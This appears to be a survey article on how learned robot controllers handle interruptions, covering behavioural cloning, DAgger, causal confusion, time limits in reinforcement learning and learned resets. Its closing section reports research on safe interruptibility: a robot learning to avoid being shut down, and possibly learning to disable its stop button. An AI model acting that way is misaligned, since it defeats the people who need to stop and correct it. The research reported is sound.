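# Interruptions and Unexpected Events in Learned Robot Control

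## Learned controllers and kinds of interruption

A robot's controller is the software that turns sensor readings into movement. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote that software by hand, and in factories they also arranged the surroundings to suit it. In their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe the production line as a place built to exclude surprises, with human supervisors who step in when one occurs anyway. A learned controller gets its behaviour from data instead, and developers now try such controllers in ordinary homes, which are not built to exclude surprises. Objects slip, cameras cut out, and people bump into the robot or change their minds about the job. An interruption is any such event that disrupts a task under way.

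### The policy and its loop

A learned controller is built around a policy, a function that turns what the robot observes into its next action or actions. Control engineers write $u(t) = \pi(x(t), t)$, where $x$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $u$ is the command to the motors and $\pi$ is the policy. The dependence on $x$ is important because a stored sequence of commands depends only on time. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that crosses a grid towards a goal. In still air, the stored sequence and the policy produce the same path. When wind pushes the robot off that path, a robot replaying the stored sequence continues with the same commands and misses the goal, whereas the policy has an action for the square where the robot landed.

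That policy has a good action for every square because somebody computed each one. A learned policy also returns an action for every input, but only training makes that action good, and training covers a small part of what can happen in a kitchen.

The robot applies its policy in a repeating cycle, which *rMuscle* (2026), a paper on making robot models run faster, divides into observing, inferring and executing. The robot collects camera images, an instruction and its own joint angles, computes what to do, and does it. For an arm with seven joints and a gripper, the output is eight numbers, one position or velocity per joint and a command to the gripper (Sa, Park and colleagues, *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, 2026). Simpler controllers underneath convert these numbers into torques at the joints, as *From Inference Efficiency to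 Embodied Efficiency* (2026) describes. The layers of a robot's software run at different speeds. In a small drone, for example, the map might refresh twice a second, the route planner ten times and the flight controller two hundred times (Gammelli and colleagues).

The example from here on is a robot arm beside a kitchen counter. It must pick up a cup, carry it to an open dishwasher and set it upside down in the upper rack. One camera views the scene from above, and another is mounted on the arm's wrist.

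### How training produces a policy

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions people took in recorded demonstrations. For the cup, a person would steer the arm through the job by remote control, perhaps fifty times, while a computer stored the images, the joint angles and the person's command at every instant. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, then adjusts the policy until its output lies close to the person's. Sa and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

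$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(o,\ell) - a \rVert^2\right],$$

the average squared distance between the policy's action, given observation $o$ and instruction $\ell$, and the action $a$ that the person took. There is nothing in this formula about cups or racks, or about whether the job got done. It measures agreement with the person on the recorded observations and puts no constraint on the policy anywhere else, which is why a small error can lead to a slightly unfamiliar observation and from there to a larger error.

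Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. Nobody shows the arm what to do. A programmer defines a reward, for instance 1 when the cup stands in the rack and 0 otherwise, and the training algorithm alters the policy so as to raise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because the arm tries bad actions as well as good ones, it passes through states that no competent demonstrator would enter, some of them with the cup lying on its side. The price is slow and indirect feedback: the reward arrives at the end, and the algorithm has to work out which of several hundred actions earned it. The method also has a blind spot of its own, since a policy that met no shoves in training has had no chance to learn about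 shoves. Some recent systems combine the two methods, with demonstrations first and practice afterwards.

Both methods usually divide experience into episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. Sa and colleagues score the outcome as 1 if the final observation satisfies the instruction and 0 if it does not. In practice, a person, a second model or a set of written conditions determines the score. A person or a script then resets the robot and its surroundings to a starting state, for example with the cup on the counter and the arm folded. Resets keep training orderly, but they also remove much useful experience. If every dropped cup ends the episode, the data contain no examples of what to do after a drop, though a robot in a kitchen has to continue from whatever state the interruption left.

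Among learned policies, vision-language-action models (VLAs) attract most of the attention today. These large policies take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output robot actions. Developers start with a model that has learned from internet data to relate pictures to text, then train it further on robot data. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) trace the name to RT-2, a 2023 model. They also report two traits that matter a great deal for interruptions.

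A robot needs commands tens of times a second to move smoothly, but the largest version of RT-2 computes only one to three times a second, and OpenVLA, a smaller open model, about six times. Most recent vision-language-action models (VLAs) for robot arms bridge the gap by predicting a short run of future actions, called an action chunk, at each pass. Most VLAs also lack memory and work from the current instant alone. Long histories take computing time to process, and a policy trained on them can come to depend on cues that merely accompany the right action.

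### Stored states and inferred ones

Without learning, a programmer would probably handle the cup with a finite state machine, which consists of named states, a set of possible inputs and a rule that gives the next state for each pair of state and input. Gammelli and colleagues use a parking gate as an example, with four states: down, raising, up and lowering. The cup task might need REACH, GRASP, CARRY, PLACE and DONE. Within each state, a feedback controller measures where the arm is, compares that with where it should be, and moves the arm according to the difference.

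This program always stores its current step in a variable, with a value such as CARRY. A typical learned policy has no such variable, so each time round the control loop it must infer from camera images and joint angles whether the arm has not yet begun, is carrying the cup, or has just released it.

The explicit program also has drawbacks. Its designer must foresee each situation and write the response, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that the number of states can multiply with every additional fact that matters. Four yes-or-no facts about the cup job (door open, rack pulled out, cup in the gripper, cup upright) already give sixteen combinations for each phase. Still, an engineer can find a missing rule by reading the program. A learned policy returns an action for any input, and an engineer cannot find where those actions stop making sense by reading its millions or billions of parameters.

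### Four kinds of interruption

An interruption can change the physical world, the robot's access to it, how the controller runs, or what a person wants. Published lists often mix these kinds. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for the robustness of robot models, puts moved targets, dead cameras, displaced joints and reworded instructions in a single table of events during a task, although they pose quite different problems to a controller.

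#### The world or the body is disturbed

A disturbance changes the physical state, as when the cup slips in the gripper, something bumps the arm, or someone pushes the rack back in. *DiMuRe* (2026), a paper on recovery in robot arms, simulates slips that lower the held object by 3 to 5 centimetres and shift it by up to 2 centimetres along each horizontal axis. It also simulates arm displacements that move each of seven joints by up to 0.15 radians, or nearly 9 degrees. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a benchmark of changes in the middle of a task, adds moved receptacles and obstacles that appear in the way.

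The conventional program needs no special rule to recover from a knock, because feedback corrects the resulting error. It does need a rule for a lost cup, which switches it from CARRY back to REACH when the gripper's sensor detects that the fingers are empty. Without that rule, the arm moves to the rack and goes through the motions of placing a cup.

When a robot drops a cup halfway to the rack, a learned policy receives a wrist image of the empty gripper but no explicit signal that the cup is gone. The demonstrations may contain no such image, and the policy may well continue the carrying motion because the rest of the scene matches carrying. If the cup has landed upright on the counter, however, the scene may resemble the start of an episode closely enough for the policy to reach for the cup again, even though nobody wrote a rule for dropped cups.

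The right response varies even among disturbances that people cause. *Tripwire* (2026), a study of robots that work around people, sorts these disturbances into four groups. If a person stands in the robot's route, the robot must wait or go around. If a person moves the target, the robot must approach it again at its new position. If a person closes a refrigerator that the task needs open, the robot must reopen it or adjust its plan. If a person chops vegetables within a metre of the robot but touches nothing it needs, the robot must carry on while keeping clear. A state machine needs a detector and a rule for each case, while a policy has to tell the cases apart from images that all show a person close by.

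#### Sensing or connection is lost

When the wrist camera goes dark, or the network fails between the arm and the remote computer on which some VLAs run, the robot loses access to a scene that keeps changing. The failure itself does not alter the objects in the scene. When the camera or link comes back, the scene does not return to its earlier state, as *LIBERO-Pro2.0* makes explicit in its definitions.

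A conventional program can check the time stamp on every image and switch to a HOLD state when the newest one is too old. A learned policy may receive only an array of numbers, without a time stamp. The network will convert even an all-black image into an action. A frozen image is worse because it looks ordinary. It might show the gripper a hand's breadth short of the rack while the joint angles, still up to date, place the gripper among the plates. Unless training included such contradictions, there is little reason to expect the policy to act on the joint angles rather than the image. Sensor noise and sudden lighting changes, both of which *CALVIN-MAX* introduces mid-task, are borderline cases because images keep arriving but carry less usable information or look unlike the training data.

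#### The controller is paused and restarted

Somebody pauses the robot to answer the door and restarts it five minutes later. The state machine still has CARRY in memory and resumes from there. That is right if nothing has changed, but not if someone else has taken the cup out of the gripper during the pause. A careful programmer therefore makes the state machine check the sensors before the robot moves.

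A policy that acts only on the current observation has no stored state that can become outdated. After an interruption, it resumes from the scene as it is now. This helps when the current image is enough to determine what to do, but sometimes it isn't. For example, a clean cup on the counter beside an open dishwasher may be one that the robot has not yet moved, or one that somebody has just taken out to use. The two situations can look identical but require opposite actions.

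A policy with memory could in principle distinguish these cases. After a five-minute pause, though, its record contains two consecutive frames taken five minutes apart, and the demonstrations may contain no such jump. They may also contain no example of an arm stopping mid-carry and then moving again, if no demonstrator ever stopped there. Any actions that the policy computed before the pause but has not yet executed are based on an observation that is now five minutes old.

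#### A person changes the task or orders a stop

In a state machine, a stop command is an input that triggers a transition from any state to HALT. In a hierarchical state machine, programmers can write this rule once by grouping the working states under a parent state and giving the parent a transition to HALT. Such rules strongly guarantee how the machine will respond to a very short list of commands, but it has no response to "leave that one, it's cracked" unless someone anticipated that remark.

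By contrast, a VLA accepts any sentence as input, and Kadam and Parsa describe a system, Hi Robot, that accepts corrections from the user while it works. But the network receives the word "stop" as text, together with an image of a cup held over a rack, and in every demonstration the arm lowered the cup just after that image. Whether the arm halts depends on how strongly training associated the word with staying still. A stop button that bypasses the policy avoids this problem, although an engineer still has to choose whether the arm should freeze, lower the cup or go limp.

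The policy must also distinguish a new instruction from a rewording of the current one. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes an event that rewords the instruction but keeps the goal, the objects and the required order of actions, so the policy should continue as before. A real change of task is difficult for a different reason, because it leaves the earlier task unfinished. If the arm is holding a cup when the user asks for the plate instead, it must first put the cup down somewhere, even though the new instruction does not mention the cup.

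### Withstanding, recovering and being interruptible

People call a robot "robust" for several largely unrelated reasons. It may withstand a disturbance and continue the task with hardly any deviation, which control engineers call disturbance rejection. It may recover, returning to a state from which it can finish the task and then continuing. Or it may be interruptible, meaning that a person can stop, pause or redirect it at any moment without harm or resistance.

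A robot arm with stiff joints and fast feedback can withstand strong disturbances yet be unable to recover when one disrupts its task. If someone bumps the arm's elbow while it is carrying a cup to a rack, the cup barely moves. But if someone knocks the cup out of the gripper, the arm continues to the rack, opens its fingers over an empty slot and retracts.

A lighter arm with a weak grip might drop a plastic cup at every bump, but find it on the counter each time and eventually deliver it. Such an arm recovers well even though it withstands almost no disturbance. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back to the Familiar Future* that recovery is difficult because the policy must act from views less familiar than those of a normal run, even though the task remains physically possible and the policy has the low-level skills. They set aside irreversible cases such as physical damage, which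 would include a china cup shattering on the floor.

A robot can be interruptible without either of these abilities. For example, an arm that halts on command, holds the cup level and waits for a new instruction is interruptible, even if a slight nudge would make it drop the cup and it could not find the cup again.

An arm can withstand disturbances and recover from them very well without being interruptible. Suppose someone grabs its forearm to make it stop. The feedback controller measures a deviation from the planned path and pushes back harder. The person then pulls the cup out of the gripper and puts it on the counter, and the policy, given images of an empty gripper and a cup within reach, picks the cup up again. A test that counted cups in racks would score both responses as correct. A hand that grips the arm on purpose and a hip that bumps it by accident can exert the same force,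 so better disturbance rejection doesn't help the robot tell them apart. To determine what the person wants, the robot needs another source of information, such as a spoken word, a button, or what its cameras show about the person.

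## Copying people and the growth of small errors (since 1989)

A good demonstrator makes few mistakes, so the recordings used for behavioural cloning contain few examples of recovery. This was already a problem for the first learned driving system. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its inputs were a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, an even coarser range-finder image, and one number for whether the road had just been lighter or darker than its surroundings. It used these to choose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, and it then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. It drove about as well when he replaced the range-finder data with a constant, obstacle-free image, because training had given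 that sensor little weight.

The artificial scenes placed the van at many positions and angles on the road. Pomerleau wanted to train on real driving instead, but he saw that a human driver would provide examples only of accurate driving. The network also needed examples of returning to the centre of the road after an error.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), he generated the missing examples. While a person drove, software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres. It moved nearby pixels further than distant ones to keep the perspective right, and adjusted the steering direction paired with each image to compensate for the apparent displacement. Every frame yielded fifteen examples, including fourteen that showed corrections the driver never had to make.

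Long straight stretches caused a different problem, because a network trained on hundreds of near-identical frames would lose its ability to take a curve. Pomerleau kept a store of 200 scenes and replaced fifteen at a time, the ten that the network handled best and five picked at random. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road where it had not trained.

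The method works because geometry gives both parts of each new example, namely how the road looks from half a metre further left and how to steer back. No comparably simple formula gives the wrist camera's view of a slipping cup or the finger movement that would keep it from falling, so for most manipulation tasks somebody has to collect examples of recovery.

### How far a small error can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly a cloned policy can do without such examples. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's average error rate on states from the expert's own runs, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run. For a policy $\pi$ and an expert $\pi^*$,

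$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities to make a first mistake. The other measures how long the damage can last.

A cup task of 200 steps lasts 20 seconds for an arm that chooses ten actions a second. If the policy errs on one expert state in a thousand, the chance of at least one error during a run along the expert's path is at most $200 \times 0.001 = 0.2$. After that error the arm may be in an unfamiliar state, where nothing in its training prevents further errors. If the first error comes at the first step, the extra cost of the run can reach the full 200, which makes the expected extra cost $0.2 \times 200 = 40$. In that worst case, one run in five goes wrong from the first step, although the policy agrees with the expert on 99.9% of recorded states. Doubling the number of steps at the same error rate would raise the bound to 160.

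These figures are for the worst case. Ross and Bagnell found a problem with this rate of growth, so nobody can prove a smaller limit for all tasks. In many tasks, though, small errors do less harm. For example, a cup two centimetres from its usual place may need almost the same grasp.

A different bound applies if the error rate describes the states that the learned policy itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that in this case

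$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With the same numbers the extra cost is at most $0.2u$. If the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of 5, that comes to 1 instead of 40. If the mistake drops a china cup on the floor, no expert can repair it, $u$ may approach 200, and the bound is back at 40.

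The two values of $\varepsilon$ can differ greatly. A policy that errs once in a thousand of the expert's states may err far more often in the states it reaches itself, so the second bound is useful only once training has lowered the error rate in those states.

### DAgger and its price

Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure for doing so, DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a learning algorithm trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
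2. The robot runs that policy, mistakes included, while a computer records the states it reaches.
3. For each of these states, the expert gives the action they would have taken. The computer stores the answer, but the robot does not carry it out.
4. The algorithm trains a new policy on all the data so far, old and new.
5. The robot runs the new policy and the cycle repeats. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that performed best in validation.

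If a driving policy drifts towards the kerb in step 2, the expert's answers in step 3 show how to steer away from it. Keeping the old data stops the next policy from getting worse at ordinary driving. In a variant, the expert does some of the driving in early rounds, so that a very poor first policy does not fill the dataset with useless states.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Adding more laps by the human expert did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike. Bagnell (2015) reports in *An Invitation to Imitation* that this policy failed three or four times a lap. He rules out an overly simple steering rule as the cause, because a linear one was adequate for the track. He also rules out overfitting, because the policy's error on held-out human data was close to its training error.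 With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about a thousand examples each.

Their experiment with *Super Mario Bros.* is closer to the problem of interruptions. The cloned character often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the data contained no example of jumping from right beside it. Under DAgger the character also got stuck in the early rounds, but each time the expert supplied the actions needed to get free.

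A game automatically puts a fallen kart back on the track, but on a real arm, step 2 means deliberately running a policy that still makes mistakes. At 50 attempts per round, 15 rounds would take 750 attempts. Each would require a reset, and some would break a cup. At 200 steps per attempt, the expert would have to give 150,000 answers. The number of rounds required by the theory could be even higher, since it grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

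The answers are also hard for a person to give. Someone who turns a steering wheel while the car ignores it doesn't get the feedback people normally use to steer. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, point out that developers also can't always put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy reaches. Developers of today's large robot models often have the person take over the controls instead.

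DAgger is also limited in handling interruptions because it collects states that the policy reaches through its own actions. If the arm never drops a cup during step 2, and nobody knocks one out of its gripper, the expert never labels a state with a dropped cup. The $uT\varepsilon$ bound then does not cover a robot that people bump into, unless somebody also bumps into it during data collection.

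The method has nevertheless worked outside games. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned to fly between the trees of a dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. Its remaining crashes happened when it dodged a tree, lost sight of it because the camera's view was narrow, and then flew sideways into it while avoiding the next one. Bagnell suggests adding memory, but memory has a serious side effect in cloned policies.

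### Why a copied policy may not resume

Memory gives a policy a record of what the robot has just been doing. In recordings of smooth human movement, that record predicts what comes next very well. For example, a turning car usually keeps turning, and a stopped car usually stays stopped. A speed reading provides much of the same information.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained networks to drive in CARLA, a simulator of town traffic. The networks learned to copy a program that had full knowledge of the simulated town, using a camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed as inputs. Some of the cars stopped, for instance at a red light, and did not start again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

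A rough calculation shows how training produces it. Suppose a car waits at a light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second. The driver stays still in 299 of the 300 frames and pulls away in one. A policy that follows the rule "at zero speed, do not accelerate" is right 99.7% of the time without finding the traffic light in the image. But when that policy drives, a car that stops never starts again, because the rule keeps its speed at zero. A low average error rate on the recordings can therefore hide an error that leaves the car stuck.

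Codevilla and colleagues measured the problem by counting the failed episodes in which the car had made no attempt to accelerate for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose as the training data increased from 2 to 100 hours. In most conditions the cars drove best with only 10 hours of data. The researchers' explanation is that extra hours consist mostly of the same few common situations, so examples that fit the false rule accumulate faster than the rare exceptions to it.

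Training the network to predict the car's speed from the image as a second task reduced the problem. This pushed the network to use visual cues such as free space ahead or the colour of a traffic light. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, and some cars still failed to restart. The random seed used for training also had a large influence. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one crashed more often and the other tended to stop where there was no danger.

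This all happened in simulation, with a scripted demonstrator, but the same mechanism could affect the arm at the kitchen counter. People who steer an arm by remote control hesitate, typically just before they close the gripper, and during a hesitation the best prediction is that the arm will stay still. If the policy receives joint speeds or recent images, pausing the arm in the middle of a carry gives it the same cue. A policy that works from one image and the joint positions has no speed reading to rely on, but it can still freeze in any pose where the demonstrators habitually waited.

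#### Mistaking an effect for a cause

The inertia problem is a case of what de Haan and colleagues call causal misidentification, now better known as causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It scores very well on the recordings but fails on the road, because the light stays off until the network itself brakes. With the dashboard masked, the same network has to use the sight of a pedestrian as its cue to brake, and it drives well.

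De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several standard control problems and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In *Pong*, they printed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. The policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the policies without it, or never reached that level. In *Pong*, the policy that saw the previous action had the lower error on held-out demonstrations, so relying on this usual check of a trained network would have meant choosing the worse player.

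They also draw on driving results by Wang and colleagues from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network with access to the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one without it. But when it controlled the car, it covered little more than half the distance and had about twice as many collisions as the other network, although collision counts varied widely between runs.

The causal account explains why interruptions reveal the flaw in such policies. In a demonstration, the car's speed and the colour of the light change together because the driver responds to the light. When somebody pauses a robot, its speed drops to zero for a reason unrelated to the task. In causal inference, this is called an intervention, because it sets one variable from outside and breaks its usual connection to the others. A policy that learned the real cause can resume as soon as the person lets go, but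 one that learned to copy its last action keeps the robot still, since that was the last action.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes finding the real causes by experiment. Each of the $n$ separate factors in the input may or may not matter, which gives $2^n$ candidate explanations. De Haan and colleagues train one network on random selections of the factors, so that it can act under any of the candidates. They then either ask the expert about states where the candidates disagree, or run the candidates and keep those that earn more reward. The first approach needed far fewer answers from the expert than DAgger did. However, the method requires a scene already divided into meaningful factors, and a raw camera image is not divided that way.

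In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the state in which an episode starts and use the results to decide which factors to hide from the policy. Their method requires no expert to question and no reward. They demonstrate it on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a simple arm. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the most common false cue, the previous action, using only recorded data.

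Pomerleau had encountered a small version of the problem in 1989. His network had to indicate whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and it received its previous output as an input. Since the correct output rarely changed between images, the network could have scored well by repeating the previous one. Early in training, he replaced this input with random values until the network had learned to determine the road's relative brightness from the image.

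### Testing the theory of error growth

Later theorists have disagreed about how pessimistic to be. An article on AIhub describes an analysis that treats imitation as a game between a learner and an opponent who looks for differences between the learner and the expert. In this analysis, much as in the older ones, the gap between learner and expert grows with the square of task length when the learner has only recordings, and in proportion to task length when it can use a simulator or question an expert.

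*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) reaches a milder conclusion. The original bound has two parts, the chance of any mistake during an episode and the largest possible loss from a ruined episode, which were 0.2 and 200 in the cup example. If an episode counts simply as a success or a failure, the second number is 1 however long the task lasts. The first number need not grow with the task's length either. Fifty demonstrations of a 400-step task contain twice as many examples as fifty of a 200-step task, so the error rate per step may fall as the task gets longer.

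The experiments in that paper fit this picture. The policies learned by maximising the probability of the expert's recorded actions, and the scoring kept the total reward on the same scale for every task length. For a simulated walking robot, the gap between the policy's reward and the expert's at a given number of demonstrations did not depend on task length. In the Atari game *BeamRider*, the gap shrank slightly as the task got longer. These results are encouraging for long, undisturbed tasks, but they give no assurance about a shove, which can put the robot in an unfamiliar state even if the policy has made no mistake.

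Robot arms raise another difficulty because their actions are continuous. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound depends on how often the policy's action differs from the expert's, and a motor command given to several decimal places practically always differs a little. The effect of these small deviations depends on whether they shrink or grow. A deviation of one millimetre soon disappears if each step reduces it by 5%, but reaches 13 centimetres after a hundred steps, or ten seconds, if each step increases it by 5%. Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) find severe error growth for continuous actions, so the milder result does not carry over to robot arms in general.

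Experiments in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) cast doubt on whether accumulated error is the main reason that cloned policies fail. Park and Levine built a simulator with scripted demonstrators that imitate features of human data: narrow paths, smooth variation, occasional mistakes with recoveries, and actions that depend on what the demonstrator did earlier. The simulator produces demonstrations so quickly that a policy can train on an effectively unlimited supply. On the two tasks tested this way, policies that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did much better.

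A policy that commits to a run of actions has fewer chances to go wrong, but work on human demonstrations by Lazzati and colleagues (2026), cited by Park and Levine, suggests that the benefit comes from something other than reduced error growth. In that work, a policy that chose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old, could match one that committed to a run of actions, despite having just as many chances to err as an ordinary single-step policy. The other main hypothesis is that a demonstrator's next movement depends partly on what they were already doing, which the current state may not reveal.

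Park and Levine also revisit the finding that more data can hurt, which Codevilla and colleagues had blamed on the makeup of their driving data. In the new simulator, policies trained on 50,000 episodes of one task did slightly but measurably worse than policies trained on 10,000, and a network four times larger did not remove the gap. Because both sets came from the same source, biased data cannot be the whole explanation.

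One hypothesis Park and Levine consider is that a network which has nearly memorised its demonstrations stays in familiar states by following the closest recorded run. They have only indirect evidence for it. If it is right, high scores on undisturbed tasks may be weak evidence that a robot can recover from disturbances, because a push can leave it too far from any recorded run to follow one.

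## Interrupted agents in reinforcement-learning theory (since 1999)

A cloned policy outputs only an action, so it has no measure of whether the current activity is still worth continuing. Most reinforcement-learning methods learn such a measure. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the total reward the learner can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards discounted. The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected total if the learner first takes action $a$ in state $s$. Theorists call the learner an agent, and in the work below it is mostly a marker on a grid rather than a robot. An agent can use these values to compare continuing its activity with doing something else, but they can also lead it to avoid places where people interrupt it.

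### Breaking off an action early

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), Sutton, Precup and Singh extended reinforcement learning to actions that last many steps, which they called options. An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of ending in each state. For the cup arm, a carrying option could start whenever the gripper holds a cup and end at the rack. The ending rule can also cover mishaps, as in their example of an arm controller that ends either when the joints reach their target or when an unexpected event takes the arm outside the states the controller can handle.

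An agent that must run every option to its end cannot change its plan in between. Sutton and colleagues therefore considered an agent that reconsiders at every step. Let $\mu$ be its rule for choosing options, and let $Q^\mu(s,o)$ be the value of continuing option $o$ from state $s$ to its end and following $\mu$ afterwards. $V^\mu(s)$ is the value of choosing afresh in $s$. A new rule $\mu'$ makes the same choices as $\mu$, except that it breaks off an option whenever

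$$Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s).$$

The theorem states that $V^{\mu'}(s) \ge V^\mu(s)$ in every state, with strict inequality wherever there is some chance of a break-off.

This follows from comparing an agent that always follows $\mu$ with one that may end its current option early but follows $\mu$ after that. The two behave identically until the second agent ends its option early. At that point, its expected total reward from there on rises from $Q^\mu(s,o)$ to the larger $V^\mu(s)$, so permission to end one option early cannot lower its expected reward. The same reasoning applies to every later option, and an agent with permission to end all of them early is following $\mu'$.

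Switching controllers early can save substantial time. In one example, an agent crosses a plane using seven controllers, each of which steers straight to a landmark. It needs 600 steps if it must reach each chosen landmark before switching, and 474 if it may switch early and cut the corners. The best path with unrestricted small movements takes 425. In another example, the agent moves a mass using a controller that brings the mass to a complete stop halfway. Switching before the stop cuts the time from over 200 steps to 121.

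The proof's guarantee holds only if the values are correct. If the arm underestimates the value of carrying, it will abandon a good carry. Estimates are likely to be worst in the unfamiliar states that interruptions produce, such as when the cup is half out of the gripper.

### A pause is not the end of the task

The theorem covers interruptions that the agent chooses. An interruption by a person or a clock can corrupt the values the agent learns.

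A common way to learn values is to move each estimate towards a target. After an action that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the agent's own current estimate. This use of one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. If the task is over, no further reward can follow, and the target is just $y = r$.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many programs also use $y = r$ when an episode stops only because time has run out. Suppose the cup arm has two moves left, bringing the cup over the slot and then releasing it, and the release earns a reward of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first move is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. But suppose the time limit falls between the two moves in half the training attempts. If the program records those attempts as completed tasks,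 their target is 0, and the learned value of the first move settles near 4.5, half the correct value.

The correction is to keep bootstrapping. The program still resets the robot but uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the target, which is 9 in every attempt. Pardo and colleagues note that this is valid for any early ending that the task itself does not cause, so it should also apply when somebody pauses the arm to answer the door.

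They tested the correction on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, the corrected agent could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that the correction also significantly improved results for other simulated bodies, especially the four-legged Ant and the running HalfCheetah. It also found that researchers often overlook the correction or leave it out of their descriptions.

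When a deadline is part of the task itself, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input, because the same state is worth less with two seconds left than with twenty. Given this input and a limit of 300 steps, Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. It gained some distance but would have fallen immediately afterwards. This behavior suits a task that ends at the limit, but it is unsuitable for a robot whose operator might let it keep running.

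Bootstrapping also depends on a reasonable value estimate for the state in which the episode stopped. If people always stop the arm just short of the rack, the agent has no data about what lies beyond that point. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from widely varied states, so that the agent also explores the later parts of a task.

### Learning to undo an action

On a real robot, somebody has to carry out the resets, and learning stops while the robot waits. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained an agent to do most of this work itself. The agent learns a forward policy for the task and a reset policy that returns everything to the starting state. For the cup arm, the forward policy would put the cup in the rack and the reset policy would return it to the counter.

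The reset policy also has a value function, which serves as a safety check. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, then $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ estimates the probability that the agent can still undo things after action $a$. Before the forward policy carries out an action, the program checks whether

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}.$$

If the reset policy's estimated value for an action falls below a threshold, the system blocks the action and hands control to the reset policy. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. An arm about to let go of a cup at the edge of the counter should fail this test. A person steps in only when the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the threshold.

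In a small gridworld, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, the agent learned somewhat more slowly than one reset manually after every episode, but eventually earned the same reward with half as many resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended up with a higher reward, because it spent less time lying at the bottom.

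Resetting also helped in a task where nothing could go permanently wrong. The agent had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Without resets, an agent that caught the ball by chance kept it in the cup, which earned the maximum reward, and never learned to catch it from below. With a reset policy, the agent kept returning the ball to its hanging position and got the practice it needed.

This is close to training for recovery, because every early abort leaves the reset policy with a half-finished task to put right. But the work leaves important gaps. All the experiments were in simulation, where a program can check exactly whether a reset has succeeded, while a real robot would have to judge this from its cameras. The agent also cannot learn that a state is dangerous until it has been in that state or a similar one, so it will break some cups while learning. And the method treats all manual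 resets as equally bad, although Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

### Safe interruptibility

An early abort should affect what the agent learns because it marks a real danger, but a person's stop command perhaps should not. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it in. Trips outside therefore often earn nothing, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners still want the boxes fetched. In a worse case, an agent might learn to disable its stop button.

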